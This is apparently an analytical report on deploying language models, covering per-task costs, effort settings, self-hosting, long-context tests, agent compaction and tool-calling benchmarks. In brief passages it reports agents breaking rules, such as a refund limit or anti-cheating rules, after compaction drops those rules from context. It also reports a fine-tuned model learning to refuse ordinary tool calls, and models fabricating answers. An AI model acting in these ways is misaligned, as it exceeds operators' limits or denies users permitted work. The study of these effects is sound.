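The gap in running cost between GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra is smaller than the gap in their token prices, in large part because GLM reasons at greater length. GLM generated 170 million output tokens on the index and Astra generated 42 million. At list prices, that output costs about $750 for GLM and $2,100 for Astra, so an elevenfold difference in price per token becomes a less than threefold difference in cost. GLM-5.3-Flash generated 150 million tokens, but at 50 cents per million they cost only $75. A low enough price can offset even very long reasoning, though the user still has to wait for it.

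Some of the difference in token counts may come from the tokenizer, the part of a model that splits text into tokens. Artificial Analysis counts tokens the way each host bills them, so a model that splits the same sentence into more pieces gets a higher count. These counts are right for calculating a bill but less suitable for judging how efficiently a model reasons, because 170 million GLM tokens and 42 million Astra tokens are in different units.

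For agents, input can cost more than output. Fable 5.2 used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens on the index, a ratio of about 100 to 1. At list prices, the output costs $11,000. The input costs between about $5,700, if all of it came from the cache, and about $226,000, if none did. If only 5% of the input missed the cache, that 5% would cost about as much as all the output.

The price of cached input is therefore worth checking before the headline price. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it cut the cached input price from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens, but the model's headline price was still among the highest. Artificial Analysis estimated that the cut reduced the cost per task by about $1.40, or 27%.

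More turns also mean more input, but not necessarily better work. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged about 88 turns per AA-Briefcase task, among the most of any model, and wrote slightly more than Fable 5, but scored about 720 Elo points lower. Artificial Analysis found no strong correlation between turns and performance across models. Extra turns spent checking documents do seem to help, however. Fable 5 viewed its rendered documents 21 times per task and Opus 4.8 viewed its own 12 times, and the two scored highest for presentation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview checked about once every ten tasks and often submitted files it had never viewed.

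### Effort settings

Most published scores are for a model's highest effort setting, which is usually a poor starting point for deployers who care about cost. Fable 5.1 wrote 11 times as many tokens at its maximum setting as at its lowest, which raised its score on version 4.1.1 from 58 to 66. Moving from the second-highest setting to the maximum raised the score only from 65 to 66, but increased the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

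Effort matters more on harder tasks. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest settings doubled from 10 points to 20 with the move to the new index. Lowering effort may do little harm on easy requests but could make a research agent's results much worse.

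A cheaper model at high effort can outscore a more expensive one at low effort for similar money. GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort scored 20 points higher than Opus 5.5 at low effort and cost 29 cents more per task. A comparison of models only at their maximum settings would not show this option.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 cost $17.79 per task on AA-Briefcase at maximum effort, $14.26 one setting lower and $10.41 at the setting below that. All three settings beat Fable 5, which cost $22.30. Five weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis had put Fable 5's cost on the same benchmark at more than $31. Because the estimated cost of one model fell by more than a quarter in that time, small cost differences between models deserve little weight.

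At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 also needed 44 minutes per index task on average, which rules out live conversation whatever the price.

### Cheaper capability and larger bills

The cost of reaching a given score has fallen fast. In late September, Artificial Analysis compared three successive versions of OpenAI's Sol model at maximum effort. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale by mid-July, cost $1.99 per task, GPT-6 Sol cost $1.05 and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72. GPT-6.1 Sol also scored five points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of GPT-6 Astra, then about two months old, at about 15% of Astra's cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

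The cost fell for different reasons in each version. GPT-6 Sol's list price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounts for nearly all of the saving. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same list price as GPT-6 Sol and wrote 10–30% more tokens, but cost 31% less per task. That saving must have come from the input. OpenAI halved the price of cached input, and the model may also have needed fewer turns.

The best value has also shifted between open-weight and proprietary models. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 and cost 4 cents per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 55 at 99 cents and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 at $1.78. A month later, three proprietary models, from OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, cost between 21 and 31 cents per task, less than the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 32 cents. The larger open-weight Kimi K3 cost 94 cents, nearly as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher and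 cost $1.04 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

By November, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on the firm's cost frontier, meaning that no other model in the comparison scored at least as well for less money. Chinese open-weight developers had none, despite low prices per token. These results apply to the index's mix of tasks at the hosts' prices that month.

The cost of reaching a fixed score fell, but the newest and best model became more expensive to use. Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even after the cut in the cache price, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Anthropic then cut the list price by a fifth for Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), but the cost per task on version 5 of the index doubled, from $13.04 for Fable 5.1 to $26.54. Prices for fresh input, cached input and output all fell by 20%, so the amount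 of billed work per task must have risen by a factor of about 2.5, unless cache hits became much rarer.

Longer tasks raise bills even if the model and its prices stay the same. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.67 per task on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's benchmark, $3.26 on version 4.3 and $6.24 on version 5, while OpenAI's prices stayed at $10 and $50. Most of the increase probably came from Artificial Analysis replacing older evaluations with longer and harder ones. Deployers also lengthen tasks when they give an agent a whole project instead of a single question. Lower prices can also increase total spending by making it worthwhile to automate jobs that used to cost too much.

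Any table of costs therefore goes out of date quickly. Eight days after Anthropic's price cut, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at 20% less than its predecessor and cut its price for cached input by 60%. Switching automatically to the latest version can also worsen performance on a particular job. GPT-6.2 Sol, whose list price was unchanged, gained two points on the general index but lost three on the firm's index of coding agents, mainly because it left out key facts when answering questions about code.

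### Running a model on one's own hardware

A deployer that runs an open-weight model itself pays for hardware by the hour instead of by the token. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). If they cost G dollars per hour and generate T output tokens per second at full load, and the deployer keeps them busy for a fraction u of the time, the cost per million output tokens is

1,000,000 × G / (3,600 × T × u)

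This cost includes input processing, so long prompts lower T. Utilisation, the fraction u, is often the hardest term to keep high.

In August, Willison thought DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 might be the best value of any model, at 14 cents per million input tokens and 27 cents per million output tokens. The model is a 167-gigabyte download, so three GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, with some room left for the requests in progress. If the GPUs rent for $2 an hour each and together generate 2,000 output tokens per second while reading ten times as many input tokens, then at full load it costs 83 cents to generate a million output tokens and read the ten million input tokens that go with them. A host charges $1.67 for the same tokens, so running the model in-house is cheaper only if utilisation is above 50%.

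Few internal systems are that busy. If requests come only during a 40-hour working week, utilisation is at most 24% and the cost rises to $3.50, about twice the host's price. The deployer can avoid this by releasing the GPUs at night or by saving batch work to run then. A host is less affected because its many customers are busy at different hours.

Caching makes the host's price harder to match. If 90% of the input comes from the cache at about 3% of the normal rate, the host's bill falls from $1.67 to $0.45. The deployer can also raise its throughput by caching, but to match that price it would have to nearly double the 2,000 tokens per second, even with its GPUs busy around the clock.

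A larger model such as Kimi K3 would need at least twenty of the same GPUs just to load its 1.56 terabytes of weights. At $2 an hour each, twenty GPUs cost $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month, regardless of how many requests the deployer sends. Spare machines and the salaries of the people who run the system would be extra.

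## Tests of how much context models can use

A model's stated context window doesn't show how much text it can use well. Usable context is the longest input with which the model still does a given task acceptably. It varies by task, so the same model may handle a million tokens in one job and fail at 30,000 in another. By late 2026, both proprietary and open-weight models had stated windows of up to a million tokens, according to *Beyond Context Length* (2026), so a buyer learns little from comparing the stated figures.

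### From needle tests to harder ones

The best-known early test is needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides a one-sentence fact in a long run of unrelated essays and asks the model about it. RULER, a set of thirteen synthetic tasks from 2024, includes finding several hidden facts at once, tracking a variable through the text and picking out the most frequent words. Most models of the time could use no more than about half of their claimed window. Frontier models have since improved so much that *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) calls RULER "largely saturated" for them.

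Finding a fact in a long input is easier than most of the work a deployer wants done. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Models that scored similarly on recall differed in how well they tracked changing information and learned patterns from the text, and both abilities got worse as inputs grew. Even the strongest open-weight models tested struggled with both at 128,000 tokens, although the test left out the large Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models.

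The difficulty of the question matters as well as the length of the context. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128K tokens and made them harder in several ways. Scores fell steeply for every model, including those that did well on the easier versions.

Layout also affects accuracy. *Staying on Task* (2026) tested eight open-weight models with reasoning off or at its minimum, and accuracy fell as tables grew longer. At 128K tokens, the models did worse on rows in their original order without ID numbers than on shuffled rows with numbers. Numbering the rows of a long table is easy for a deployer to try.

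### Eight kinds of task, up to a million tokens

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models on eight kinds of task. Three are synthetic: linking eight items hidden in a text, combining scattered facts, and following connections in a large network. Four are closer to real work: finding the passages that answer a question, learning to label text from a long list of examples, working on a code repository, and recalling details of a long conversation. These seven come in up to eight lengths, from 8K to 1M tokens. The eighth kind uses documents at their original length.

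For each of the seven, the score is the average height of the curve that plots results against input length. Because each length is double the one before, the interval from 512K to 1M is half of the full range, so the score up to 1M mostly reflects very long inputs. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the synthetic, applied and original-length results, so a low result on any one of them makes the overall score low.

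| Model | Overall score, 8K–128K | Overall score, 8K–1M | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | 71.0 | 54.4 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 26% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 64.4 | 50.5 | 22% |
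| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 63.9 | 46.4 | 27% |
| GLM-4.7, reasoning off (open-weight) | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

The average decline across all 26 models was 24%. This understates the effect of length because it includes the original-length results, which are the same in both columns. On the synthetic tasks alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell by 31%.

Up to 128K tokens, most models' scores fell by a similar amount each time the input length doubled. Beyond that, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and a few others kept declining gradually, while some models dropped suddenly. From 128K to 256K, GLM-4.7 fell from 30 points to 7 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 66 to 54. Some of these drops happened because the test software cut out the middle of any input longer than the model's window. This affected Opus 4.5 at 256K, since its window is 200K, and Kimi K2.6 at 512K and 1M, since its window is 256K.

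DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best open-weight model in both ranges, but it trailed the leader by 6 points on the shorter inputs and 11 on the longer ones. A deployer with prompts under 128K tokens therefore gives up less by choosing an open-weight model than one with prompts of several hundred thousand.

The ranking also depended on the task. Up to 128K, Kimi K2.6 came 18th on the synthetic tasks but sixth on the applied ones, ahead of GPT-5.5. It scored only 36 on linking hidden items but 95 on learning from examples. GPT-5.2 came third on the synthetic tasks and twelfth on the applied ones. Over the full range, it still scored 98 on learning from examples, but its score for finding the right passages fell from 75 to 31. Most models' code results declined little with length, so a deployer building a coding assistant could easily reject the right model because of a poor needle test score.

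Scores also depend on settings. The open-weight GLM-5 scored 64 up to 128K with reasoning on and 50 with it off. All these models were available by May 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to the newest models, but the differences between tasks are a good reason to test any model on the work it will do.

### Document questions and invented answers

Many deployers use long context mainly to answer questions about their own documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models on this task, using 172 billion tokens. Roig filled a database with made-up facts and generated documents from it with templates, so software could mark every answer and no model could have seen the documents in training. Some questions needed one document, and others needed a total or comparison across many. A third group asked about people or details that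 were not in the documents, so any specific answer was fabricated.

The test covered 26 models at context lengths of both 32K and 128K tokens. The median loss in accuracy at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28 points, and GLM 4.7 lost 3. Invented answers became more common in 19 of the 26 models.

Eleven models also took it at 200K, which was within their stated windows, so overflow cannot explain these results:

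| Model | Accuracy at 32K | At 128K | At 200K | Invented answers at 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94% | 88% | 83% | 11% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91% | 80% | 72% | 28% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86% | 83% | 57% | 47% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93% | 86% | 38% | 72% |

The last column shows how often each model made up an answer to a question about a missing fact. GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 looked safe at 128K but were close to useless at 200K, so deployers need to test at the longest input they expect to send. Accuracy fell most on questions that span many documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B still answered 82% of single-document questions correctly at 200K, but its accuracy on totals and comparisons fell from 93% at 32K to 61% at 200K.

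These figures are close to best-case, because Roig used the temperature (how randomly a model picks each token) that gave each model its best accuracy at each length. Many deployers set temperature to 0 for consistency, but on long inputs this made some models repeat themselves endlessly. With 128K of input, Llama 3.1 8B ran on until it was cut off in 14% of answers at temperature 0, compared with 2% at temperature 1. The study included no proprietary models, so it cannot show whether they invent less. Its models are also about a year old, and its template-made documents are more regular than a real company's files.

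### What a long context costs to serve

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more it costs to generate text when the context is long. To generate each token, a model uses stored data about all the tokens before it. A longer context means more work per token. It also means more stored data in memory, so the same machine can handle fewer requests at once.

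They ran three open-weight models on eight or sixteen rented GPUs and recorded the highest output speed at each window size. Each generated token cost more with a 256K window than with a 16K window: 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. In the earlier formula for running a model in-house, this corresponds to a lower T, the number of tokens generated per second.

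The request lengths in this test were spread evenly up to the window size, so the ratios apply to a system that regularly receives long requests. A deployer that allows 256K but mostly receives short requests should see a much smaller penalty. The test also did not count the initial processing of the input.

Deployers who pay by the token mostly don't see this difference, because hosts usually charge the same rate at any length. Exceptions include the surcharge on long prompts to GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who runs a model in-house gets the saving directly. On a desktop machine, several models took about twice as long per token at the longest contexts as at the shortest.

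### Three ways to manage an agent's history

Accuracy can drop as an agent's context grows, even when all the relevant information is still there, which is one reason why *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of long agent runs rather than a last resort. Belcak and colleagues compared three approaches:

- **Full history.** The harness keeps every action and result in one growing conversation.
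- **Compaction at a threshold.** When the conversation reaches a set length, the model writes a handover note. The harness then starts a new conversation with the original task and the note.
- **Compaction after every action.** The model takes one action, sees the result and updates the note, and the harness discards everything else.

The most useful notes focused on the remaining work rather than giving a balanced summary of what had happened. They contained the task nearly word for word, what the agent was doing and planned to do next, and the facts and file locations it would need.

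The main tests used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, including coding, terminal work, research on Wikipedia and customer service. Threshold compaction changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 points for Opus and between −3.3 and +4.4 for GPT. The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and the cost of the whole set at list prices.

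| Context limit | Opus 4.5, solved | Opus 4.5, bill | GPT-5.6 Sol, solved | GPT-5.6 Sol, bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full history) | 70.0% | $420 | 84.4% | $168 |
| 48K | 73.6% | $380 | 88.8% | $186 |
| 32K | 72.0% | $360 | 85.0% | $184 |
| 24K | 74.8% | $296 | 85.0% | $189 |
| 16K | 68.8% | $313 | 84.6% | $203 |

Most of these differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. With 500 tasks, two runs of the same system could easily differ by four points, and the largest gain, 5.6 points, came from solving five more tasks out of 89 on a terminal benchmark. The Wikipedia research questions are a likely exception, because both models lost accuracy on them at all four limits, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Perhaps this is because each answer combines facts from up to fifteen articles.

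The looser limits were also a mild test. Half of Opus's full-history runs on SWE-bench Verified stayed under 32K tokens, and half of GPT's stayed under 18K, so most tasks finished without any compaction at a 48K limit. Accuracy still held up fairly well at the more demanding 16K limit and with compaction after every action. When compacting after every action, Opus solved 70.2% of the SWE-bench tasks and GPT solved 82.4%, with a typical peak context of 7K to 8K tokens.

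### Why the savings are estimates

Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction would make these long tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper with Opus and 2.4 to 5 times cheaper with GPT. The estimates assume that a host would charge a fifth of its list price for a 16K window, a ratio averaged from the three open-weight models in the serving test. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers such a discount, so customers could not have got these savings. The real costs of serving the two companies' models are not public.

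At list prices, compaction to 16K raised GPT's bill on SWE-bench Verified by 21%. Compaction saved $22 on cached input, but added $44 of output and $13 of fresh input. Opus had longer histories, so compaction saved $146 on cached input and cut the bill by a quarter. The earlier 40-turn example gave a similar saving, but left out the extra work that can follow compaction, such as rereading files. Deployers who pay by the token should compare bills with and without compaction before setting a tight limit, particularly if cached input is cheap.

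### Compaction with open-weight models

An appendix to the study gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by five open-weight models, all in quantized versions that fit on one desktop machine.

| Model | Full history | 48K limit | 32K limit | 16K limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 72.6% | 73.0% | 73.2% | 67.8% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 70.0% | 66.8% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 68.6% | 69.4% | 68.2% | 65.0% |
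| Gemma 4 31B | 65.2% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 58.0% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 53.0% | 49.2% | 40.4% | 3.6% |

All five models lost accuracy at 16K. Qwen 3 Coder Next's success rate fell by a factor of 15, mainly because it writes so much that it had little room to make progress between compactions. Its serving cost also fell the most, but only by a factor of 7, so each solved task would cost about twice as much unless the model also used far fewer tokens per attempt. On the terminal benchmark, it lost no accuracy at 16K, while Step 3.7 Flash fell from 42% to 28%.

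Three of the five models kept their coding accuracy at a 32K context limit, and that limit would save a good deal of memory on a small machine. But the appendix doesn't cover the large open-weight models that compete with frontier ones. Belcak and colleagues measured the serving costs of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 but not their accuracy under compaction, so anyone deploying either model would have to test its accuracy themselves.

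### What a summary loses

Any summary much shorter than the original leaves something out. *KVMem* (2026) states formally that if two different histories produce the same summary, an agent that has only the summary cannot answer a later question whose answer depends on which history occurred. The model has to write the summary before it is clear which details will matter. A customer's remark that they are moving house next month may look irrelevant until the agent has to choose a delivery address.

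Belcak and colleagues concede that a note of fixed size can't hold an unlimited number of results. Their example is an agent that tosses coins and later has to report one particular toss. They propose saving the full history in a file that the agent can search, so that nothing is permanently lost. They also accept that some tasks may benefit from a long context, and that when an agent works with a person, its notes have to preserve the person's preferences as well as the state of the task.

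*CompAct-Bench* (2026) found much larger losses. It uses 200 research, coding and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without compaction. Twelve frontier models each summarised the history partway through a task, and one fixed model then continued from the summary with a limited number of actions. That model finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser. A few tasks would have failed on a fourth attempt without compaction, but surely not the nearly one-third that failed even with the best summariser.

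Differences in design may explain much of the gap between the two studies. Every task in *CompAct-Bench* included a compaction, usually with one model working from another's notes, and the action limit made it hard to recover lost information. In the other study, many tasks never reached the compaction threshold, and each model read its own notes. Deployers that hand work from one model to another, or limit an agent's turns, are likely to see results closer to those in *CompAct-Bench*.

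An agent can also finish its task while breaking a rule that compaction has removed from its context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested five compaction methods with three frontier models on long research and programming tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has the smallest window of the three, did worse when compaction happened earlier. For the other two, which have million-token windows, the timing made no measurable difference to the score. But on one benchmark, the first summary omitted about a third of the rules against cheating, and later summaries omitted more. Rules such as a refund limit therefore belong in the fixed instructions that the harness sends with every request, and the shop's own program should enforce them too.

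### Reading only part of a long document

Long documents can be handled similarly. Belcak and colleagues stored them as files and gave the agent ordinary search commands instead of pasting the text into the prompt. In one Kalamang translation task, the agent searched a grammar of the language, about a million characters long, for a word from the sentence and then read the 36 lines around it.

On 100 questions about sets of reports averaging 100K tokens, selective reading with a 16K limit raised Opus's accuracy from 65% to 84% and GPT's by one point from 82%. Unlike compaction, it also lowered the bill for both models at list prices available to deployers, from $52 to $26.50 for Opus and from $37.60 to $11.60 for GPT. But on LongBench v2, a broader set of long-document questions, it raised GPT's accuracy by 1.8 points and its bill by 14%.

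Some of the study's larger gains are less convincing. Accuracy rose by 23 to 25 points on BABILong, a test in which the model must reason about short facts hidden in books. The test has 550 questions at five lengths up to a million tokens. If a fifth of them were at the longest length, those alone would need 110 million tokens, but the full-input runs used only about 70 million in total. The longest texts must have been cut short, so the search agent was compared with a model that had not seen all the text. The largest estimated saving, a factor of 233, comes from a needle test in which a simple keyword search finds the answer.

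Small open-weight models may gain a lot from managing their own context. *Trained Agentic Context Management* reports results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, after training it to do this. On a test of combining scattered facts, it trailed GPT-5.4 on shorter documents but matched it on those longer than 40K tokens. GPT-5.4 was the only proprietary model in the comparison, and newer ones may do better.

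### Tools also take up the window

Many systems give agents tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Most MCP software puts every tool's full description and every result into the context, which leaves less room for the user's input and the model's reasoning (*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, 2026).

Tool definitions can take up a lot of context. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses a figure of 200 tokens per tool, or 20,000 for a hundred tools. PayPal's agents started each session with 140,200 tokens of definitions, 70% of a 200K window (*Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway*, 2026).

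Smaller context windows fill up faster. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), 98 tool definitions took up 60% to 73% of the 32K-token window of open-weight models running on laptops. The models never called 39 of those tools in any scored trial, so the simplest remedy was to remove them.

Another remedy is to load tools on demand. The model starts with only a search tool and uses it to load matching tool definitions. This cut PayPal's starting load to 1,300 tokens. A search typically added about 2,500 tokens of definitions and took 0.6 seconds on average. *Smart Tool Selection* (Tzolov, 2025) reports overall token savings of 34% to 64% with the same method in Spring AI, a software framework.

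With caching, space is often a bigger concern than money. PayPal's 140,200 tokens would cost $1.12 as fresh input to Claude Fable 5.2 and less than 3 cents from the cache, but they would take up the same space in the context window either way. A model can also start choosing tools badly once 30 to 50 are loaded, according to Anthropic's *Tool search* page. If tools are loaded on demand instead, the search may miss the right one, and for an agent that constantly uses the same ten tools, searching only adds a step.

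Tool results need separate treatment because they keep accumulating after the tool definitions have loaded. Anthropic's *Manage tool context* page suggests letting the model write a short script that makes several calls, which avoids a round trip to the model for each result. A deployer can also make the tools return less. An order lookup that returns only the five fields the agent needs will use far fewer tokens over 40 turns than one that returns the customer's whole record.

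### When a larger window is worth paying for

Hosts charge for the tokens in a request, not for the size of the context window, so unused context adds little to the bill. A large window raises costs if the deployer has to choose a more expensive model to get it, buy more memory to run it, or send long prompts to use it.

Long prompts are most useful when nearly all of the text matters and a keyword search would miss some of it, such as when an insurer wants every contradiction in a claim file. They also suit jobs where the model learns from thousands of labelled examples, since some models did this almost perfectly in tests of up to a million tokens. A single long call may also be faster than an agent that makes ten searches.

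A long prompt can also be justified when many questions are about the same text. Storing a 500,000-token manual in Fable 5.2's cache costs $5, and each later question then costs 10 cents in input, as long as questions arrive no more than five minutes apart. If an agent that searches the manual costs 25 cents per question, the long prompt becomes cheaper in total at the 33rd question. This works only if the model still answers accurately at 500,000 tokens.

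For agents, a moderate context window with some room to spare is often enough. The longest full-history runs on SWE-bench Verified reached 200K tokens with Opus, the model's maximum, and 173K with GPT, but typical runs were far shorter. A larger window is more useful if the chosen model handles compaction badly, as Qwen 3 Coder Next does, or if forgetting a detail would cause serious problems and the harness keeps no searchable record.

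A deployer can measure how much context a model can use by asking it questions with known answers and surrounding the relevant documents with more and more of the deployer's own files, up to the longest input expected in use. Some questions should have no answer in the files, to check whether the model makes up answers. The deployer can also repeat the questions while having the model read only selected parts of the files, to see whether the long prompt is needed.

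## Tests of individual tool calls

The quickest way to test tool use is to give a model a request and some tool definitions, take the call it writes, and compare that call with a known answer. A tester can do this a thousand times for a few dollars. The result is usually one percentage for "tool-calling accuracy", which can combine the answers to four different questions:

- Is the call valid, that is, correctly formed?
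- Is it the right tool for the request?
- Are the arguments right? These are the inputs that the model passes to the tool.
- Does the model refrain from calling anything when no tool fits?

Suppose a shop's agent has two tools, one that looks up an order and one that cancels it. A customer asks to change the delivery address on order 4417, and the model writes this:

`cancel_order(order_number=4471)`

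The call is valid because the tool exists and the argument is a whole number, as the schema requires. But the customer didn't want to cancel, and two digits in the number are swapped. The model shouldn't have called a tool at all, since neither available tool can change an address. It should have told the customer so or passed the request to staff.

To answer the last three questions, a tester needs a known right answer, which somebody has to write in advance.

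### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

BFCL, from the University of California, Berkeley, has become the standard public test of tool calls. For single requests, its scorer compares the tool's name and each argument's name, type and value with a stored answer. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that this method can cover thousands of functions because no tool has to run. Some requests have no suitable tool, and the model should respond to those without making a call.

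The project has added harder material over time. Version 1 had questions written by the benchmark's own team, and models may since have been trained on them. According to *STAR* (2026), version 2 added tool definitions and requests from real users to reduce that problem. Version 3 added conversations with several turns, for which the test program runs the calls in simulated systems, such as a file store or a travel agency, and checks the systems' final state. Version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to the *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* page from Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the test.

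The overall version 4 score mostly measures longer work. EvalScope's *bfcl_v4* page lists the weights as 40% for search and memory tasks, 30% for conversations, 20% for single requests and 10% for not calling a tool when none fits. The separate scores are more useful to a deployer interested in single calls.

BFCL's scorer can also be too strict. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), a study of routing, used its own, more tolerant scorer to regrade GPT-5.3-chat's answers to 2,351 single-turn BFCL questions, and the model's score rose from 84.1% to 86.7%. For example, BFCL's scorer rejects a list of search keywords if their order differs from the stored answer, or "15 June" where the stored answer has "15th June". It also rejects a call that leaves out an optional argument whose default value was already right.

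These mistakes matter much more outside BFCL. On xLAM-60K, another public set of questions, BFCL's scorer passed 17% of the same model's answers and the tolerant one passed 82%. A deployer that reuses BFCL's scorer on its own tools could easily reject a good model. The tolerant scorer may pass some wrong answers, because it accepts phrases with similar meanings.

### Recent BFCL results for open-weight models

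Agarwal and colleagues tested two open-weight models and six proprietary ones on samples from version 3. The table shows the share of correct answers under the team's own scoring.

| Model | Basic single requests (100) | User-contributed single requests (139) | Conversation turns (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 78% | 77% |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 96% | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-5-nano | 87% | 76% | 58% |
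| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 89% | 63% | 68% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (open-weight) | 86% | 73% | 39% |

Some models with similar scores on basic requests (first column) differed much more on conversation turns. The two open-weight models were three points apart on basic requests and 29 points apart on conversation turns. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-chat tied on basic requests, but GPT-5.4 scored 15 points higher on conversation turns.

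Kimi's conversation score is not quite comparable with the others. The test program required a tool call in every reply, and Kimi's host did not enforce this, so Kimi could stop when it had finished. The other models had to keep calling tools up to a limit of 21 calls, and an extra call could undo finished work. On the other hand, Kimi lost 66 of the full set of 1,490 turns to errors in the host's API.

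Its results on other single requests were also erratic. Kimi K2.5 scored 39% on xLAM-60K, where Qwen 3.5 9B scored 65%. A 50-point drop between two sets of fairly similar questions may reflect how a host or test program handled the calls more than the model's ability.

Kimi K2.5 is also three releases behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the table is a poor guide to the best open-weight models of late 2026. BFCL remained in use. Its test software had a release numbered 2026.3.23, and in October Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) used BFCL to test small models they had trained, in *Small agents should know what their tools do*.

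Their results show that training can easily upset a model's judgement about when to call a tool. Public collections of tool-use examples include many refusals. After training on these collections, a small open-weight model scored 31.4% on BFCL's basic requests, down from 88.0%, because it had learned not to call tools. Removing the refusals from the training data brought the score back to 84.8%. Tests that resembled the training data had shown no problem. Filtering the examples differently taught the model not to decline. A deployer that trains an open-weight model on its own examples therefore needs to test it both on requests that call for a tool and on requests that don't.

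### Good format, wrong call

The International Tool Calling dataset tests format, tool choice and arguments separately. Zhang and Zhu (2026) published it in March in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*. It has 17,540 requests in 29 languages for 3,571 real web services from 40 countries. Zhang and Zhu tested 24 models on 1,750 of the requests.

The format score is the share of replies in the required layout. The selection score rewards a model for naming every tool the request needs and penalises it for naming others. The argument score works similarly, but counts an argument as right only if the tool, the argument's name and its value all match. Choosing the wrong tool therefore lowers both the selection score and the argument score.

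| Model | Format | Selection | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 89% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3 (open-weight) | 100% | 83% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (open-weight) | 99% | 83% | 71% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 61% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (open-weight) | 98% | 52% | 43% |
| GLM-4-9B (open-weight) | 98% | 42% | 33% |
| watt-tool-8B (open-weight) | 6% | 88% | 74% |

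Eighteen of the 24 models scored above 90% for format. Their scores ranged from 42% to 89% for tool selection and from 33% to 82% for arguments, so a high format score is a poor predictor of whether a model makes the right call. Larger models did not always do better either. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did much worse than the 32-billion-parameter one trained for code.

A low format score can also be misleading. The model watt-tool-8B, trained specially for tool calls, scored low because it left out the reasoning that the test required in each reply, but it still chose tools better than any other open-weight model.

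The models also made different kinds of mistakes. In about 47% of its selection errors, GPT-4o named a tool that didn't exist, compared with less than 1% for DeepSeek V3. A harness can catch these errors and ask the model to try again. In nearly all its other selection errors, DeepSeek V3 left out a tool the request needed or added an unnecessary one, and neither mistake produces an error message. GPT-4o's lead in selection might therefore have been wider than six points in a system with retries.

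All the models in this test are from 2024 or early 2025, so the ranking is out of date. The test may also have favoured GPT-4o, which wrote the requests and was one of three models that drafted the reference answers, although people made the final selection.

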